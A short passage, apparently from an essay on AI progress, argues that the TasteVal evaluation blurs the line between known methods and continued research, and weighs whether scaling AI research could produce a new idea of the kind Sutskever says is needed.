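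*TasteVal* also makes it harder to separate known methods from continued research. If AI systems can do the research, a developer can use compute on known methods to get new ones. Critics such as Sutskever could then be right that a new idea is needed, but scaling could still produce it. That would require AI to find an idea as important as a more efficient way of learning, which is much harder than running efficient experiments on eight questions that people set.
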